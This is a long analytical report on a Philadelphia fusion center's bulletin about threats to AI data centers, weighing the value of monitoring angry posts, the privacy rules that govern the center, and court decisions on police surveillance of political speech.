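Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in *Bombing Alone* (2014) and found that in about 64% of cases the offender had told family or friends of an intention to engage in terrorism. Researchers call this "leakage". The finding is a strong argument for making it easy for relatives and friends to report a worry, but a weaker one for searching social media, because offenders can tell people they know without posting publicly.

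The figure also measures only the share of attackers who gave a warning. Police reading posts need to know what share of people who write threatening posts go on to attack, which is certain to be far smaller because so many people write violent things and never act on them.

Researchers at the Soufan Center collected posts about data centers, mainly from X and Reddit, between July 2025 and July 2026. They found hundreds with threatening language, a small fraction of the total, and most of the direct threats of violence were against infrastructure. Posts that seemed rhetorical tended to combine a word like "fire" or "kill" with a vague target such as "a data center" or "everyone involved". The researchers found that people mostly used "luigi-ed" in ways that did not seem credible, so Moreno-Gama's podcast remark would have been easy to dismiss.

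This only partly supports the idea that a specific target separates a threat from an outburst, because the researchers judged credibility from the posts themselves and did not report tracking whether the people who wrote them became violent. Some of the people making threats also hid their meaning with emojis and deliberate misspellings, which makes keyword searches less reliable.

In a report citing the Gibson and Altman attacks, the U.S. Capitol Police quoted one user who said it was "logical" to threaten politicians and another who predicted violence if officials kept voting for data centers. According to Klippenstein, the police noted that neither comment was an actionable threat.

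### Why angry posts pick out the wrong people

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose 100,000 people post against data centers and 5 of them are planning an attack. If police look for angry language, they flag 4 of the 5 planners and about 2,000 other people. If they look for a named target together with signs of preparation, they flag 3 of the 5 planners and 10 other people.

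| | Angry language | Named target plus preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Planners marked | 4 | 3 |
| Other people marked | about 2,000 | 10 |
| Share of marked people who are planners | 0.2% | 23% |

In this example, angry language is evidence that someone is planning an attack, because planners are 40 times as likely as other people to use it (80% against 2%). But only 1 person in 20,000 is a planner, so only about 1 in 500 people who use angry language is planning an attack.

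The narrower test misses two planners instead of one. To catch the extra planner, police would have to look into about 1,990 more people. If each check took an hour, the broader test would take one officer roughly a working year, and the narrower test less than two days.

The result does not depend much on the exact numbers. With 50 planners instead of 5, about 98% of the people marked for angry language would still be harmless. A defender of broad monitoring could fairly say that officers would go on to look for a target and preparations, roughly as the FBI did with Pendley. But a member of the public had picked out his posts, so the FBI began with one man rather than 2,000.

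### Whether the attacks bear the bulletin out

The Center's bulletin came four months before the shooting in Indianapolis. Of the American cases described here, only Pendley's predates the bulletin. The bulletin therefore could not have drawn on the 2026 attacks, though they can be used to test its claims.

Some of the analysts' concerns about data centers were well founded in December 2025. They said that violent people were likely to be interested in data centers, and within months somebody fired into a family's home and left a note about data centers. They also wrote that white supremacists were agitating on the subject. According to Exame, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, found members of white supremacist groups in Michigan and Texas putting up antisemitic banners and stickers about data centers.

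The forecast was less accurate about place and target. The attacks happened in Indianapolis, San Francisco and Mesa, and none of the reported incidents was in the Philadelphia region. The two clearest cases were attacks on people, at home and at an office. The quoted parts of the bulletin are about threats to infrastructure, so a commander who relied on them would have sent patrols to data centers rather than to the homes of officials voting on data centers. The Mesa explosion fits the forecast better, if data centers turn out to have been the motive.

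There is also no sign that the attacks belong to a campaign. McCabe found no organization behind them and no evidence that the attackers were influencing one another, though he thought this could change if people began copying methods and targets. Moreno-Gama probably planned his trip to San Francisco before he could have heard about the Indianapolis shooting, since he checked into his hotel there on 6 April, the day it happened.

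Sgt. Gripp's statement that the Center's assessments provide "situational awareness" suggests a reply to the calculation above. Readers can act on a bulletin about a general risk without knowing who might attack. A utility can put a better fence around a substation, and a council can improve its members' security. Lubrano recommends measures of this kind, including backup systems that keep one attack from causing a wider failure. The reply is a good defense of warning people that data centers could be targets.

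It works less well for the four indicators, which are useful only if they are more common before attacks than at other times. Months of protest and a crowded hearing came before the Indianapolis shooting, which fits the analysts' indicators. But Wu described packed town halls and protests from Maryland to Missouri to Oklahoma. Treating crowded hearings as warnings of gunfire would have produced warnings in all of those places, and the known record contains only one such shooting.

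The volume of angry posts is also an unreliable warning sign because it can largely reflect reactions to recent news. The Soufan Center recorded a surge in posts about data centers from April 2026, but found that the peaks mostly followed news, such as a story in May about drinking water near a Meta site in Georgia.

McCabe and Abrams favor a narrower approach. McCabe wants the authorities to watch for explicit support for violence and for copycat attacks, without treating peaceful opposition as a sign of radicalization. Abrams wants them to concentrate on indicators of violent intent. For Philadelphia's suburbs, the timing of the Indianapolis shooting is probably the most useful lesson. It came five days after a rezoning vote, and several township boards in the region had votes coming up. Police could have offered those officials extra protection around the voting dates without reading anyone's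 posts.

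## The Center's own rules applied to the bulletin

The Center's analysts must follow its privacy policy, a federal regulation on criminal intelligence databases (28 CFR Part 23) and a Pennsylvania statute (18 Pa.C.S. § 9106) when they collect and share information. None of these rules stops police from reading public posts or writing a general report on a threat, but they are much stricter when police keep information about a particular person. As far as outsiders can tell, the bulletin probably complied with the regulation and the statute. It is less clear whether it complied with the Center's own policy, mainly because the analysts told police to watch for boycott calls and complaints about bills.

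### Which privacy policy applies

The copy of the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center's privacy policy on the Brennan Center's website is undated. It names Thomas Nestel as privacy officer, but Nestel left that post in July 2010, according to a 2013 article by Slaughter and Lipp, two reporters for a local news site. The policy also cites an executive order of 18 August 2010, so someone apparently edited the text after Nestel left without removing his name. The Center's director released a copy on 4 November 2013, according to The Declaration's *A Fusion Center Finds Its Privacy Policy*. That copy had almost the same sentence as the undated one about a website "currently being established", so the undated copy probably dates from between 2010 and 2013.

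The Center may have replaced its privacy policy since then. A committee is supposed to review the policy every year, and the Global Justice Information Sharing Initiative's *Fusion Center Privacy, Civil Rights, and Civil Liberties Policy Development Template* (2019) gave fusion centers a revised model to work from. An edition dated April 2026 has replaced the Pennsylvania State Police's *Pennsylvania Criminal Intelligence Center Privacy Policy* (2020), which covered the state's primary fusion center. No newer policy from the Philadelphia center is public, so outsiders can check the bulletin only against the old one.

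### The three rules compared

The Office of Justice Programs' *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993) contains the regulation's wording and the Justice Department's reasons for it. The state provision is part of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Criminal History Record Information Act* (1979), which legislators have amended several times.

| | Privacy policy | 28 CFR Part 23 | 18 Pa.C.S. § 9106 |
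|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Any data about people, organizations, events or objects | Records on suspected people or organizations in databases that agencies share | Information on an individual's habits, associations and the like, compiled to anticipate or investigate crime |
| Suspicion required | Not always; tips and material useful for public safety need less than reasonable suspicion | Reasonable suspicion | Reasonable suspicion of a misdemeanor, a felony or a serious federal offense, for electronic records |
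| How long police may keep it | One year to check a tip; yearly review of the rest | Five years, renewable after review | No fixed period; police must delete obsolete or irrelevant material |
| Who may receive it | Criminal justice officials, and others responsible for public safety or health | Law enforcement agencies with a need and a right to know | Criminal justice agencies that ask, using a name or other identifying detail |

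The policy and the regulation also let police send an assessment to anyone when necessary to avoid imminent danger. The bulletin would not have qualified, because the analysts admitted they had no specific information about plans to attack.

### What the privacy policy permits

Under the policy, analysts may not seek or keep information about people or organizations "solely on the basis of" their political views or their participation in a lawful event. An analyst could not open a file on a woman just because she spoke against a data center at a township hearing.

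The word "solely" makes this protection fairly weak. Analysts may keep political information if it has a "reasonable relationship or relevance" to detecting, anticipating or preventing crime and they also have another reason to keep it. The policy does not specify how strong that other reason must be.

The Center also does not need reasonable suspicion for most of what it collects. Reasonable suspicion is one of four alternative grounds in the policy. Another covers material useful for crime analysis or public safety, "including topical searches". The policy's glossary does not define that phrase, but it presumably means searching by subject instead of by person. Looking for recent posts about AI data centers would be a topical search, and someone might have prepared the bulletin this way.

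Whatever the ground, analysts must collect the information lawfully, and either use a reliable source or note the limits of the information. Before sharing a tip, the Center's staff must also try to confirm or refute it, and mark it as uncorroborated if they cannot.

The policy also requires the privacy officer to review and approve every "analytical product" before the Center sends it out. Nobody has reported whether a privacy officer approved the bulletin, or who held the post in December 2025. The police could answer both questions without revealing anything about an investigation.

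The Pennsylvania State Police's *Pennsylvania Criminal Intelligence Center Privacy Policy* (2026) is stricter than the Center's rules in one respect. Staff may seek or keep information on a person or group only with reasonable suspicion, apart from tips and suspicious activity reports. There is no exception for topical searches. The policy is looser on tips, which staff may keep for up to ten years while they look into them.

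### Why the federal and state rules reach less than they seem to

Part 23 applies to intelligence databases funded by grants under a 1968 crime-control law. It is unclear whether the Center receives any of that money, because reporters have traced only grants from Homeland Security. But the Center promises in its own policy to follow the regulation when it handles criminal intelligence information.

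Under the regulation, reasonable suspicion requires a "reasonable possibility" that someone is involved in a definable crime, which is less than police need for an arrest but more than "a mere hunch, whim, or guess". When the Justice Department revised the regulation in 1992, one commenter proposed dropping the requirement and letting police store anything "necessary and relevant to an agency's lawful purposes". The department agreed that this standard was suitable for an agency's internal files but refused to allow it for shared databases, because the information could travel across the country and the people it described had no way to see or challenge it. Officials also thought agencies would waste time on subjects about whom they had only vague information.

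For material outside the database, the Center uses a standard close to the one the department rejected. The regulation does not prevent this. According to NCIRC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, guidance from a federal training site for police, the regulation covers only records that meet the reasonable suspicion test and that agencies share through an intelligence project. It does not cover tips, suspicious activity reports or other kinds of intelligence. It is a little perverse that police may not put weak material into the database but can share it by other routes with fewer federal restrictions.

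A critic of the bulletin could cite another passage in the 1993 commentary. The department had considered exempting analysts' work products from the regulation but decided against a blanket exemption. Analysts may not summarize unevaluated bulk material and store the summary in an intelligence system for others to use. If the network that carried the bulletin counts as such a system, the Center could have violated the regulation. The later guidance suggests otherwise, and a bulletin that describes no particular suspect does not much resemble the records the regulation was written for.

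The Pennsylvania statute protects protest more directly. Police may not keep electronic intelligence information about someone's participation in a political organization, or in organizing or supporting a nonviolent demonstration, unless they reasonably suspect that the participation is related to crime. But the statute defines intelligence information as information about "any individual", so it probably doesn't cover a general account of what opponents of data centers are writing online.

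If the bulletin contained intelligence information about an individual, the way the Center distributed it would be a problem even if police had reasonable suspicion. The statute allows one agency to give such information to another in response to a request about a name, fingerprint or similar identifier, but the Center sent its bulletin unprompted through a national network. Classifying the material as "investigative information", a separate category for inquiries into alleged crimes, would avoid the need for reasonable suspicion, but the statute restricts sharing it in much the same way.

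### The five items

The sabotage meme mentions a crime, so the analysts did not collect it solely because of anyone's politics, and the policy allowed them to reproduce it in a report. Opening a record on the owner of the Facebook account would be much harder to justify, because reposting a joke that was already circulating does not give an officer specific facts about a crime. The owner's name therefore should not go into a shared intelligence database.

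The analysts had a similar justification for citing the anti-capitalist blog post that told readers to attack. They had less reason to include the environmental and economic complaints that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, also appeared on the blog. Such complaints are ordinary political opinion. Even when they appear on the same site as a violent post, they do not help an officer judge whether a reader might attack a data center.

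The comments about Berwick are the item the policy most clearly allows. Discussion of a named site as a "potential target" is reasonable to treat as a tip, even though the site is outside the Center's region. The analysts should then have tried to check the tip before sharing it, but it is not known whether they did. Police could probably have met the reasonable suspicion standard and opened records on the commenters if they were discussing a real plan, but not if they were joking or planning a picket.

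The bulletin identifies calls to boycott or protest as something for police to watch for. The statute probably would not apply to an officer who only noted that such calls were becoming more common, but an officer who saved the organizers' names in a police database, with nothing else against them, would very likely violate it. The statute expressly covers protests and rallies. It does not mention boycotts, but its reference to any "similar form of public speech" probably includes a public call for one.

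Complaints about utility bills are the hardest posts to justify collecting. They involve no crime and no crowd for police to manage. Their only connection with crime is the analysts' judgment that "extensive criticism" may indicate a growing threat. That judgment cannot be enough by itself, because analysts could then collect any opinion by calling it an indicator. The policy requires a "reasonable" relationship to preventing crime, which implies some evidence, and the reported parts of the bulletin contain none. None of the people accused of the attacks and plots of 2021 and 2026 is reported to have complained about an electricity bill.

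### Unnamed users and an identifiable blog

The regulation and the statute mainly address the harm a secret file can do to the person it describes. Officers may treat that person differently for years because of a claim they never get a chance to correct. A bulletin about unnamed users does not do this kind of harm, but it can lead police to think worse of a whole group, which was Paul Hetznecker's complaint. Neither rule does much to prevent that. Under the Center's policy, the privacy officer's review is the main safeguard.

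Leaving out names does not necessarily make people anonymous. The policy's definition of personal information includes details that together point to one individual, even if no single detail does. An officer could find the account behind a public post by searching for its exact words. In this case, that would depend on how much the analysts quoted and whether they included account names, which the published excerpts do not show.

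The blog is a harder case because the bulletin's image and description make it easy to identify. The statute gives it little protection, since a blog is not an individual, though a person who runs one is. The regulation and the policy also cover organizations. It is debatable whether a website with unsigned posts is an organization, but a collective that publishes one probably is.

If so, police would need reasonable suspicion of the collective itself before entering it in a shared database as a suspect. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Criminal Intelligence Sharing Systems; Policy Clarification* (1999) does let them enter an organization they do not suspect if it helps to identify a suspect or is relevant to the suspect's crime. But the restriction on political information still applies to such entries, according to NCIRC's *System Data Fields to Assist in Complying With 28 CFR Part 23*.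 Police who suspected a man of arson could not list the blog in his record simply because he shared its politics.

### How the police could defend the bulletin, and where the defense fails

The police could defend the bulletin as a topical report on a threat to infrastructure. The analysts used public material, and the posts that reporters have quoted from the bulletin mostly mention sabotage or attack. The analysts admitted that they lacked specific information and gave a confidence level, which partly meets the policy's requirement to note the limits of the evidence. No reporting shows that they named a private individual. On this reading, the indicators are a forecast about public order, and the analysts did not have to open a file to write them.

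This defense works well for the meme and the Berwick comments, reasonably well for the blog post, and much less well for the indicators. A critic could say that the analysts described a lawful movement's political activity, gave no evidence connecting it with violence, and sent the description to police across the country. The critic could also say that the analysts left out context. The policy calls for information that is complete, "including the relevant context", and at least some of what they passed on was a joke.

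The critic's case is stronger on boycotts and bills, but it does not establish a clear breach. The policy bans seeking or keeping information about people and organizations because of their politics, and listing future warning signs is not quite the same thing. Officers who followed the list faced the greater legal risk. A Pennsylvania officer who responded by recording who was organizing against a local data center would violate the state statute, and the passages reporters have quoted contain no warning about this.

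### Who checks

People who suspect that the Center has a file on them will find it hard to use these rules. Under the policy, they can see their own records only through a subpoena or court order. The committee that handles complaints will not normally confirm that a record exists. The Center must audit its system every year, but one of its own representatives may do the audit. Breaking the state statute can lead to civil penalties, and the federal law behind Part 23 provides for fines of up to $10,000. These penalties are not much of a deterrent if nobody outside the Center can discover a violation.

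The Center's early history gives little reason for confidence in its internal checks. The regional task force obtained a Homeland Security grant for an intelligence center in 2006, and a group of contractors called SOSSEC planned the project from 2009 to the end of 2011. In October 2012, a bipartisan Senate subcommittee criticized how officials had handled the money. According to Slaughter and Lipp, the subcommittee found that task force officials had probably misappropriated federal funds. They describe a plan to spend grant money on building a crime center for the Philadelphia police at the same site. Federal law prohibited using the grant for construction, and the state's emergency management agency cut off the money in 2011 when it learned of the plan.

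Federal emergency officials also told the subcommittee that a fusion center on Homeland Security's public list "didn't exist". Slaughter and Lipp apparently took this to be the Philadelphia one. A small trial unit had been operating elsewhere since July 2011, according to a SOSSEC executive. The reporters wrote that the unit's existence indicated "probable Constitutional violations" going back to 2009, which overstates their evidence. Their own article dates the unit to 2011, and they found no public evidence of privacy safeguards but gave no example of someone whose rights the unit had violated.

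The reporters had a stronger case about the privacy policy. They repeatedly asked for the Center's policies from January 2013, and for ten months officials assured them that a privacy policy existed but did not produce it. The Center officially opened that June. The missing document mattered for funding as well as openness. The Declaration's *Ensuring Transparency in Philadelphia’s Fusion Center* (2013) explained that Homeland Security required centers to have an approved policy before they could spend its grants on operations. Nestel told the reporters that the policy did exist and that he believed he had seen a final draft with federal approval. Two days after their article appeared, the director, Inspector Walt Smith, hand-delivered a copy.

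The vacant privacy post was probably the more serious failure. Nestel said he had resigned because he could not do the job full time and on site, and in late 2013 the Center still had no dedicated replacement. Lipp wrote in *Does the DVIC Fusion Center Privacy Policy Do Anything?* that Smith was filling the role by default. As director, Smith was therefore responsible for both the Center's reports and the privacy review meant to catch mistakes in them. The Center may have appointed someone since, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

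Outsiders have had little success finding out what the Center's analysts write. Philadelphia police rejected two of Slaughter's requests for suspicious activity reports, according to *delaware valley intelligence center*, a page on the records-request tracking site MuckRock. In March 2021 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, filed a request about the George Floyd protests. EPIC's *Right to Know Law Request* (2021) asked for records of the Center's activities in the summer of 2020 and its use of new surveillance technology. It was one of four requests that EPIC (2021) sent to fusion centers around the country. No reply from Philadelphia is public.

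A day after EPIC wrote to the Philadelphia police, a freelance journalist asked them for the Center's 2020 threat assessments on Black Lives Matter, the Democratic Socialists of America and several other groups. *DVIC PPD Right to Know 1/20-12/20* (Skvarla, 2021) contains the correspondence. The police had a week to answer. After many reminders, they replied only "Recieved", and the correspondence ends there.

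## What the courts allow police to do with political speech

People who cannot get records from the Center can try suing it. The First Amendment probably protects most of the posts that reporters have described, and courts make it hard to punish people for political speech. But a lawsuit over the bulletin would probably still fail, because courts have been much more willing to let police read, file and share such speech.

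### Whether the posts are protected

The modern test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce "imminent lawless action" and are likely to do so.

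The Court read "imminent" strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). A sheriff and his deputies were clearing antiwar demonstrators off a street in Bloomington when Gregory Hess said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later" (or possibly "again"). The Court threw out his disorderly conduct conviction because he had not been speaking to anyone in particular and was, at worst, recommending illegal action at some indefinite time.

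*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) is the closest case to the dispute over data centers because it involved a boycott. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to demand racial equality. Charles Evers, a leader of the boycott, warned a crowd that anyone caught in the "racist stores" would have their neck broken. Some boycott supporters turned violent, including by shooting at houses. The merchants sued and won more than $1.2 million in the state courts.

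The Supreme Court reversed that judgment too. It held that the First Amendment protects a peaceful boycott for political ends, and that people are not liable for violence just because they belong to a movement in which others commit it. The Court found even Evers's speech protected, partly because any violence came weeks or months later. It said the question would have been harder if violence had followed the speech directly.

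A true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against someone. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician he had never met, including one that told her to die, and kept opening new accounts when she blocked him. A Colorado court had convicted him of stalking without requiring proof that he understood how his messages would come across.

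Based on what is public, the user who wanted to "burn down" data centers made neither a true threat nor an incitement to violence. Wishing to see something burn does not state an intent to burn it, and there is no sign that the user was urging a crowd to act. The rest of the post could change that conclusion. It would look much more like a threat if it named a building and a date, or if the user sent it to people who work at the site. Threats against property can also be crimes, since federal law prohibits threatening online to burn down a building, but prosecutors would still have to meet the *Counterman* test.

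The blog post that ended in "ATTACK! ATTACK! ATTACK!" comes closer to incitement because its author told readers to act now. But the post named no target, and someone might read it at home weeks after it went up. Brandenburg's test also requires lawless action to be likely, and a call to smash "screens" probably did not make an attack on a data center likely. The case would be different if the author had sent the same words to a crowd outside a particular building.

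The sabotage meme is an easier case. It describes a feeling of moral obligation, and people were sharing it as a joke. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a young man who had told a rally that if the Army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court called his statement crude political hyperbole, even though it was more specific than anything in the meme.

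The comments under the meme are harder to classify. If the people discussing the Amazon site near Berwick were agreeing on a plan, the incitement test would not protect them, because the First Amendment does not protect conspiracy or requests to commit a crime. The same rule applies to the image-board thread about ways to disable a data center. Federal law also makes it a crime to teach someone how to use an explosive while intending that the person use it for violence. The posts and identities needed to determine whether any of the users had that intent are not public.

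A call to boycott or protest a local data center is protected speech, and the missing context is very unlikely to change that unless the organizers were also threatening people. *Claiborne Hardware* nearly settles the question. Complaints about utility bills are even more clearly protected.

### Why fear of surveillance was not enough in *Laird v. Tatum*

These cases are about punishment for speech. An officer who only reads a protected post has not punished anyone, and the Supreme Court has made it difficult to challenge that monitoring by itself.

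In the late 1960s, after federal troops helped put down riots in Detroit and other cities, the Army built a system to collect intelligence on civilian political activity. The system relied mainly on news reports and other publications, and some agents went to public meetings. The Army sent its reports to posts around the country. Political activists sued, arguing that the system discouraged people from speaking.

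The Supreme Court dismissed *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) by a 5–4 vote because the activists had not shown that the Army had done anything to them or was about to. In earlier cases about chilled speech, the government had also used some power over the people suing, such as by requiring an oath or denying a license to practice law. The Court said that fear of officials one day misusing information is no substitute for "specific present objective harm" or the threat of it. The majority worried that judges would otherwise have to supervise how the executive branch gathers information.

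The decision disadvantages the people whom surveillance frightens most, because they may stop speaking and have no other injury to report. The majority dismissed the case even though, as Justice William O. Douglas pointed out in his dissent, the Army had exchanged its reports with the FBI, the CIA and local police.

Lower courts soon applied the decision to local police. In *Donohoe v. Duling* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a suit over police in Richmond, Virginia, who photographed people at demonstrations and political meetings. The police kept the pictures on file and made them available only to other agencies, on request. The court dismissed the suit for much the same reason.

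### The Quakers' suit against Philadelphia

The most relevant precedent is a lawsuit over the Philadelphia police's own political files. On 2 June 1970, Police Commissioner Frank Rizzo and an officer named Fencl discussed the files on national television and named some of the people and groups in them, including Philadelphia Resistance and the Friends Peace Committee, a Quaker body. *Police Threat to Political Liberty* (1979), a report by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, identifies the program as NBC's *First Tuesday*. Several individuals, Philadelphia Resistance and the regional Quaker organization sued Rizzo, Mayor James Tate and others.

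According to the appeals court's opinion in *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting of Religious Society of Friends v. H. J. Tate*, the plaintiffs also alleged that a "Political Disobedience Unit" kept about 18,000 files on people's political views, associations, personal lives and habits, separate from ordinary investigation records. They said the police kept the files indefinitely, sometimes without the subjects' knowledge, and had no safeguards on who could see them. They believed that other police agencies and private employers could get the information.

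The trial judge at first let the case go ahead, and the two sides spent more than a year and a half trying to settle. When the talks failed, the city asked the court to reconsider in light of *Laird*. Gorbey (1974), in *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting of the Religious Society of Friends v. Tate*, then dismissed the whole complaint. He thought only the broadcast distinguished the case from *Laird*, and that it was not enough. The police had revealed only that the files existed, and the plaintiffs complained only of a chill on their speech. Gorbey disapproved of the disclosure, but he feared that allowing the suit would let anyone who learned of a police investigation sue.

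In 1975 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, partly disagreed. It accepted that *Laird* blocked the claims about gathering information and sharing it within law enforcement. But it let the plaintiffs pursue their claims about the television disclosure and the alleged access for people outside law enforcement. The judges could not see what police purpose either practice served. They also recognized that being known as the subject of a police file can hurt a person's job prospects or drive members away from a group, even if the harm is hard to prove.

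| Practice alleged in *Tate* | Could the claim go forward? | Nearest equivalent for data center opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing demonstrators and keeping political files | No | Reading public posts and saving them |
| Sharing the files with other law enforcement agencies | No | Sending the bulletin through the fusion center network |
| Letting private employers and others see the files | Yes | Giving a developer information about named opponents, which nobody has reported |
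| Naming people and groups on television | Yes | An official publicly naming someone as a subject of the monitoring, which nobody has reported |

The appeals court was deciding which claims could survive a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that the allegations were true and did not order the police to do anything. AFSC's report therefore slightly overstates the ruling when it says that police must share such information only with other law enforcement agencies. Still, the opinion distinguished sharing with law enforcement, which it treated as permissible, from sharing with anyone else. As far as anyone has reported, the Center's bulletin went only to law enforcement until The Intercept published it.

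### Why singling out a group changed the result in *Hassan*

Forty years later, in *Hassan v. The City of New York* (2015), the same appeals court, the Third Circuit, heard a challenge to surveillance by the New York police. The plaintiffs were Muslims, mosques, student groups and businesses, mostly in New Jersey. They alleged that since 2002 the police had monitored at least 20 mosques, 14 restaurants and 11 shops, along with schools and student associations, because the people there were Muslim. An undercover officer went on a student rafting trip and recorded how often the students prayed. The plaintiffs said the program had never produced a lead.

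Much of this took place in public or in places open to customers and worshippers, so New York relied on *Laird*. The trial judge dismissed the suit in 2014. The appeals court reversed because the plaintiffs were complaining about discrimination as well as a chill. They said the police had singled them out for their religion, and the court held that unequal treatment is itself an injury, even if the person loses no job or government benefit and no matter how many others are treated the same way.

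The plaintiffs could also show that they themselves were under surveillance. Each said that a police report named them or a mosque or association they belonged to. One report labeled several of them a "Location of Concern". Some also described losses. A soldier said he went to mosque less often because he feared for his security clearance, and two businesses said that customers had stayed away.

New York argued that the Associated Press caused any harm by exposing the program. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that the discrimination itself was the injury, no matter who revealed it. It added that even an indirect connection between the police and the harm would have been enough, and noted evidence that city officials had publicly defended the program.

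The trial judge had thought the police were more likely looking for terrorists than trying to discriminate. The appeals court replied that discrimination can be intentional without being hostile. Deliberately selecting people by religion is not neutral, even if police sincerely want to keep the public safe, though the city can still try to justify it. The plaintiffs alleged that police who were interested in Egyptians left out Coptic Christians, which made it hard to explain the program as an interest in nationality.

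*Hassan* did not decide whether the program was illegal, only that the plaintiffs could pursue their claims. New York settled in 2018.

### What a Philadelphia opponent of data centers would have to show

A resident of Plymouth Township who stopped posting about the local project after reading about the bulletin would almost certainly lose a lawsuit over it. The resident would have feared surveillance and decided to say less, and the Supreme Court rejected that kind of harm as a basis for suing in *Laird*. Spending money to avoid surveillance would not help much. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court refused to let people create a right to sue by paying to protect themselves from surveillance they only feared.

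The owner of the local Facebook account is in a better position to sue, having been a subject of the report. So are the people behind the Philly Anti-Capitalist blog, whose post and cartoon the analysts reproduced or described in a way that anyone could trace. They might be able to sue without giving their names in public, since one of the *Hassan* plaintiffs appeared as "Jane Doe". But their post is also the one that police can most easily justify reading. The people with the most innocent speech, such as those complaining about bills, are the least likely to be able to prove that an analyst read anything they wrote.

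Besides appearing in the report, a plaintiff would have to explain why the police were wrong to select the post. *Hassan* is an imperfect guide because it was about religion, and courts are especially suspicious when officials classify people by religion. Opponents of data centers are not a comparable group under the Equal Protection Clause, so they would do better with a First Amendment claim that police had targeted them for their opinions.

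The appeals court left room for such a claim. It cited its 1997 decision in *Anderson v. Davila*, which distinguished ordinary surveillance in public from the same surveillance done to retaliate against someone for exercising First Amendment rights. Only retaliatory surveillance gave the person a separate injury to sue over. To win, a plaintiff would generally have to show that the protected speech motivated the police and that their actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

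Philadelphia would argue that its analysts were studying threats to a type of building. Supporters of data centers rarely threaten them, so a search for threats will mostly turn up opponents. This argument is strong for the posts about arson and sabotage, but weaker for the boycott calls and complaints about bills that analysts treated as warning signs. A court could decide that treating those posts as warning signs singled out a political position, but on the present evidence it seems more likely to see a badly reasoned forecast that did nothing to any particular person.

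Suing the city itself would also be difficult, because under federal civil rights law a city is liable for its own policies and customs, not automatically for whatever an employee does. The *Hassan* plaintiffs described a program that had run for about ten years and the mayor had defended. In Philadelphia there is one bulletin of about three pages, and nobody outside the police knows whether the monitoring continued. A court order to stop it would be hard to get without evidence that it was still going on. Internal messages showing that officers regularly searched for opponents by name would help a plaintiff a great deal.

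Who received the information matters more than how far it traveled. The bulletin went to police around the country, but under *Tate*, sharing within law enforcement is no more open to challenge than keeping the files. If the Center gave Amazon or another developer the names of local opponents, a plaintiff could rely on the part of *Tate* that survived. The Center's rules allow it to share some information with private entities.

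According to AFSC, a suit filed against the Michigan State Police in 1974 revealed files on more than 50,000 groups and citizens. The police had given information to private companies, and some workers were harassed or lost their jobs as a result. A person who lost work that way would have a concrete injury and would no longer have to rely on a claim that surveillance chilled their speech. Sending a company the bulletin itself would be less serious if it identified nobody, and police have good reason to warn a building's owner about a specific danger.

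The Intercept's reporting probably does not give anyone a claim like the one over the NBC broadcast, in which the police themselves named people on television. The Philadelphia police answered questions about the bulletin with a general statement defending the Center's assessments, and the parts of the bulletin that reporters have quoted do not name any of the people whose posts the analysts cited. A plaintiff could point out that the court in *Hassan* rejected New York's attempt to blame the press, but that argument works best for someone who can first show discrimination.

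A lawsuit can still change police practice without a final judgment. In Memphis, a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union led the police in 1978 to sign a court order banning political spying. AFSC reports that officials hurriedly destroyed files after the suit began, so plaintiffs in similar cases may lose evidence. Data center opponents in Pennsylvania might do better in state court, where *Laird* does not control who can sue, if they could show that police had kept records on them in violation of the state's intelligence statute.

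### The July 2026 suit over surveillance of protesters

A pending case is a useful comparison because its plaintiffs say officials did more than watch them. On 24 July 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three individuals sued the Department of Homeland Security and two of its agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection, in federal court in San Diego. The individuals, Nicole Cleland of Minnesota, Jacquelyn Ivey of South Carolina and Anna Walker of California, had been observing immigration agents in public.

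The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the department secretly adopted a policy of collecting and keeping information about protesters and observers. It quotes a memo instructing agents to record images, license plates and identification of "agitators, protestors, etc." on one form. According to the complaint, a Border Patrol agent told Cleland that he had facial recognition, and agents photographed Ivey's and Walker's license plates. The plaintiffs say the department also retaliated against observers, for example by canceling their membership in programs that speed travelers through airport security and border checks.

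Losing a travel benefit is the sort of harm missing in *Laird*. If the plaintiffs can prove that agents took it away because of lawful observation, they will have a much stronger case than someone who only knows that police read a post.

The plaintiffs also rely on the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights, except records pertinent to authorized law enforcement. They argue that the department could not lawfully collect this information and should have told the public about the new practice and invited comments. Seven of the complaint's eight counts concern administrative law and official duties, and the other is a First Amendment claim. The plaintiffs want the court to strike down the policy and forbid the department to act on it.

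The case went to Judge Anthony Battaglia, according to Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. No ruling on the merits has been reported. Observers in Maine had brought a similar suit in February, and another followed in September. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) reports that the September plaintiffs blame several federal directives, including NSPM-7, President Trump's 2025 memorandum on what it calls organized political violence. One of their lawyers called the treatment of observers "a top-down policy of retaliation".

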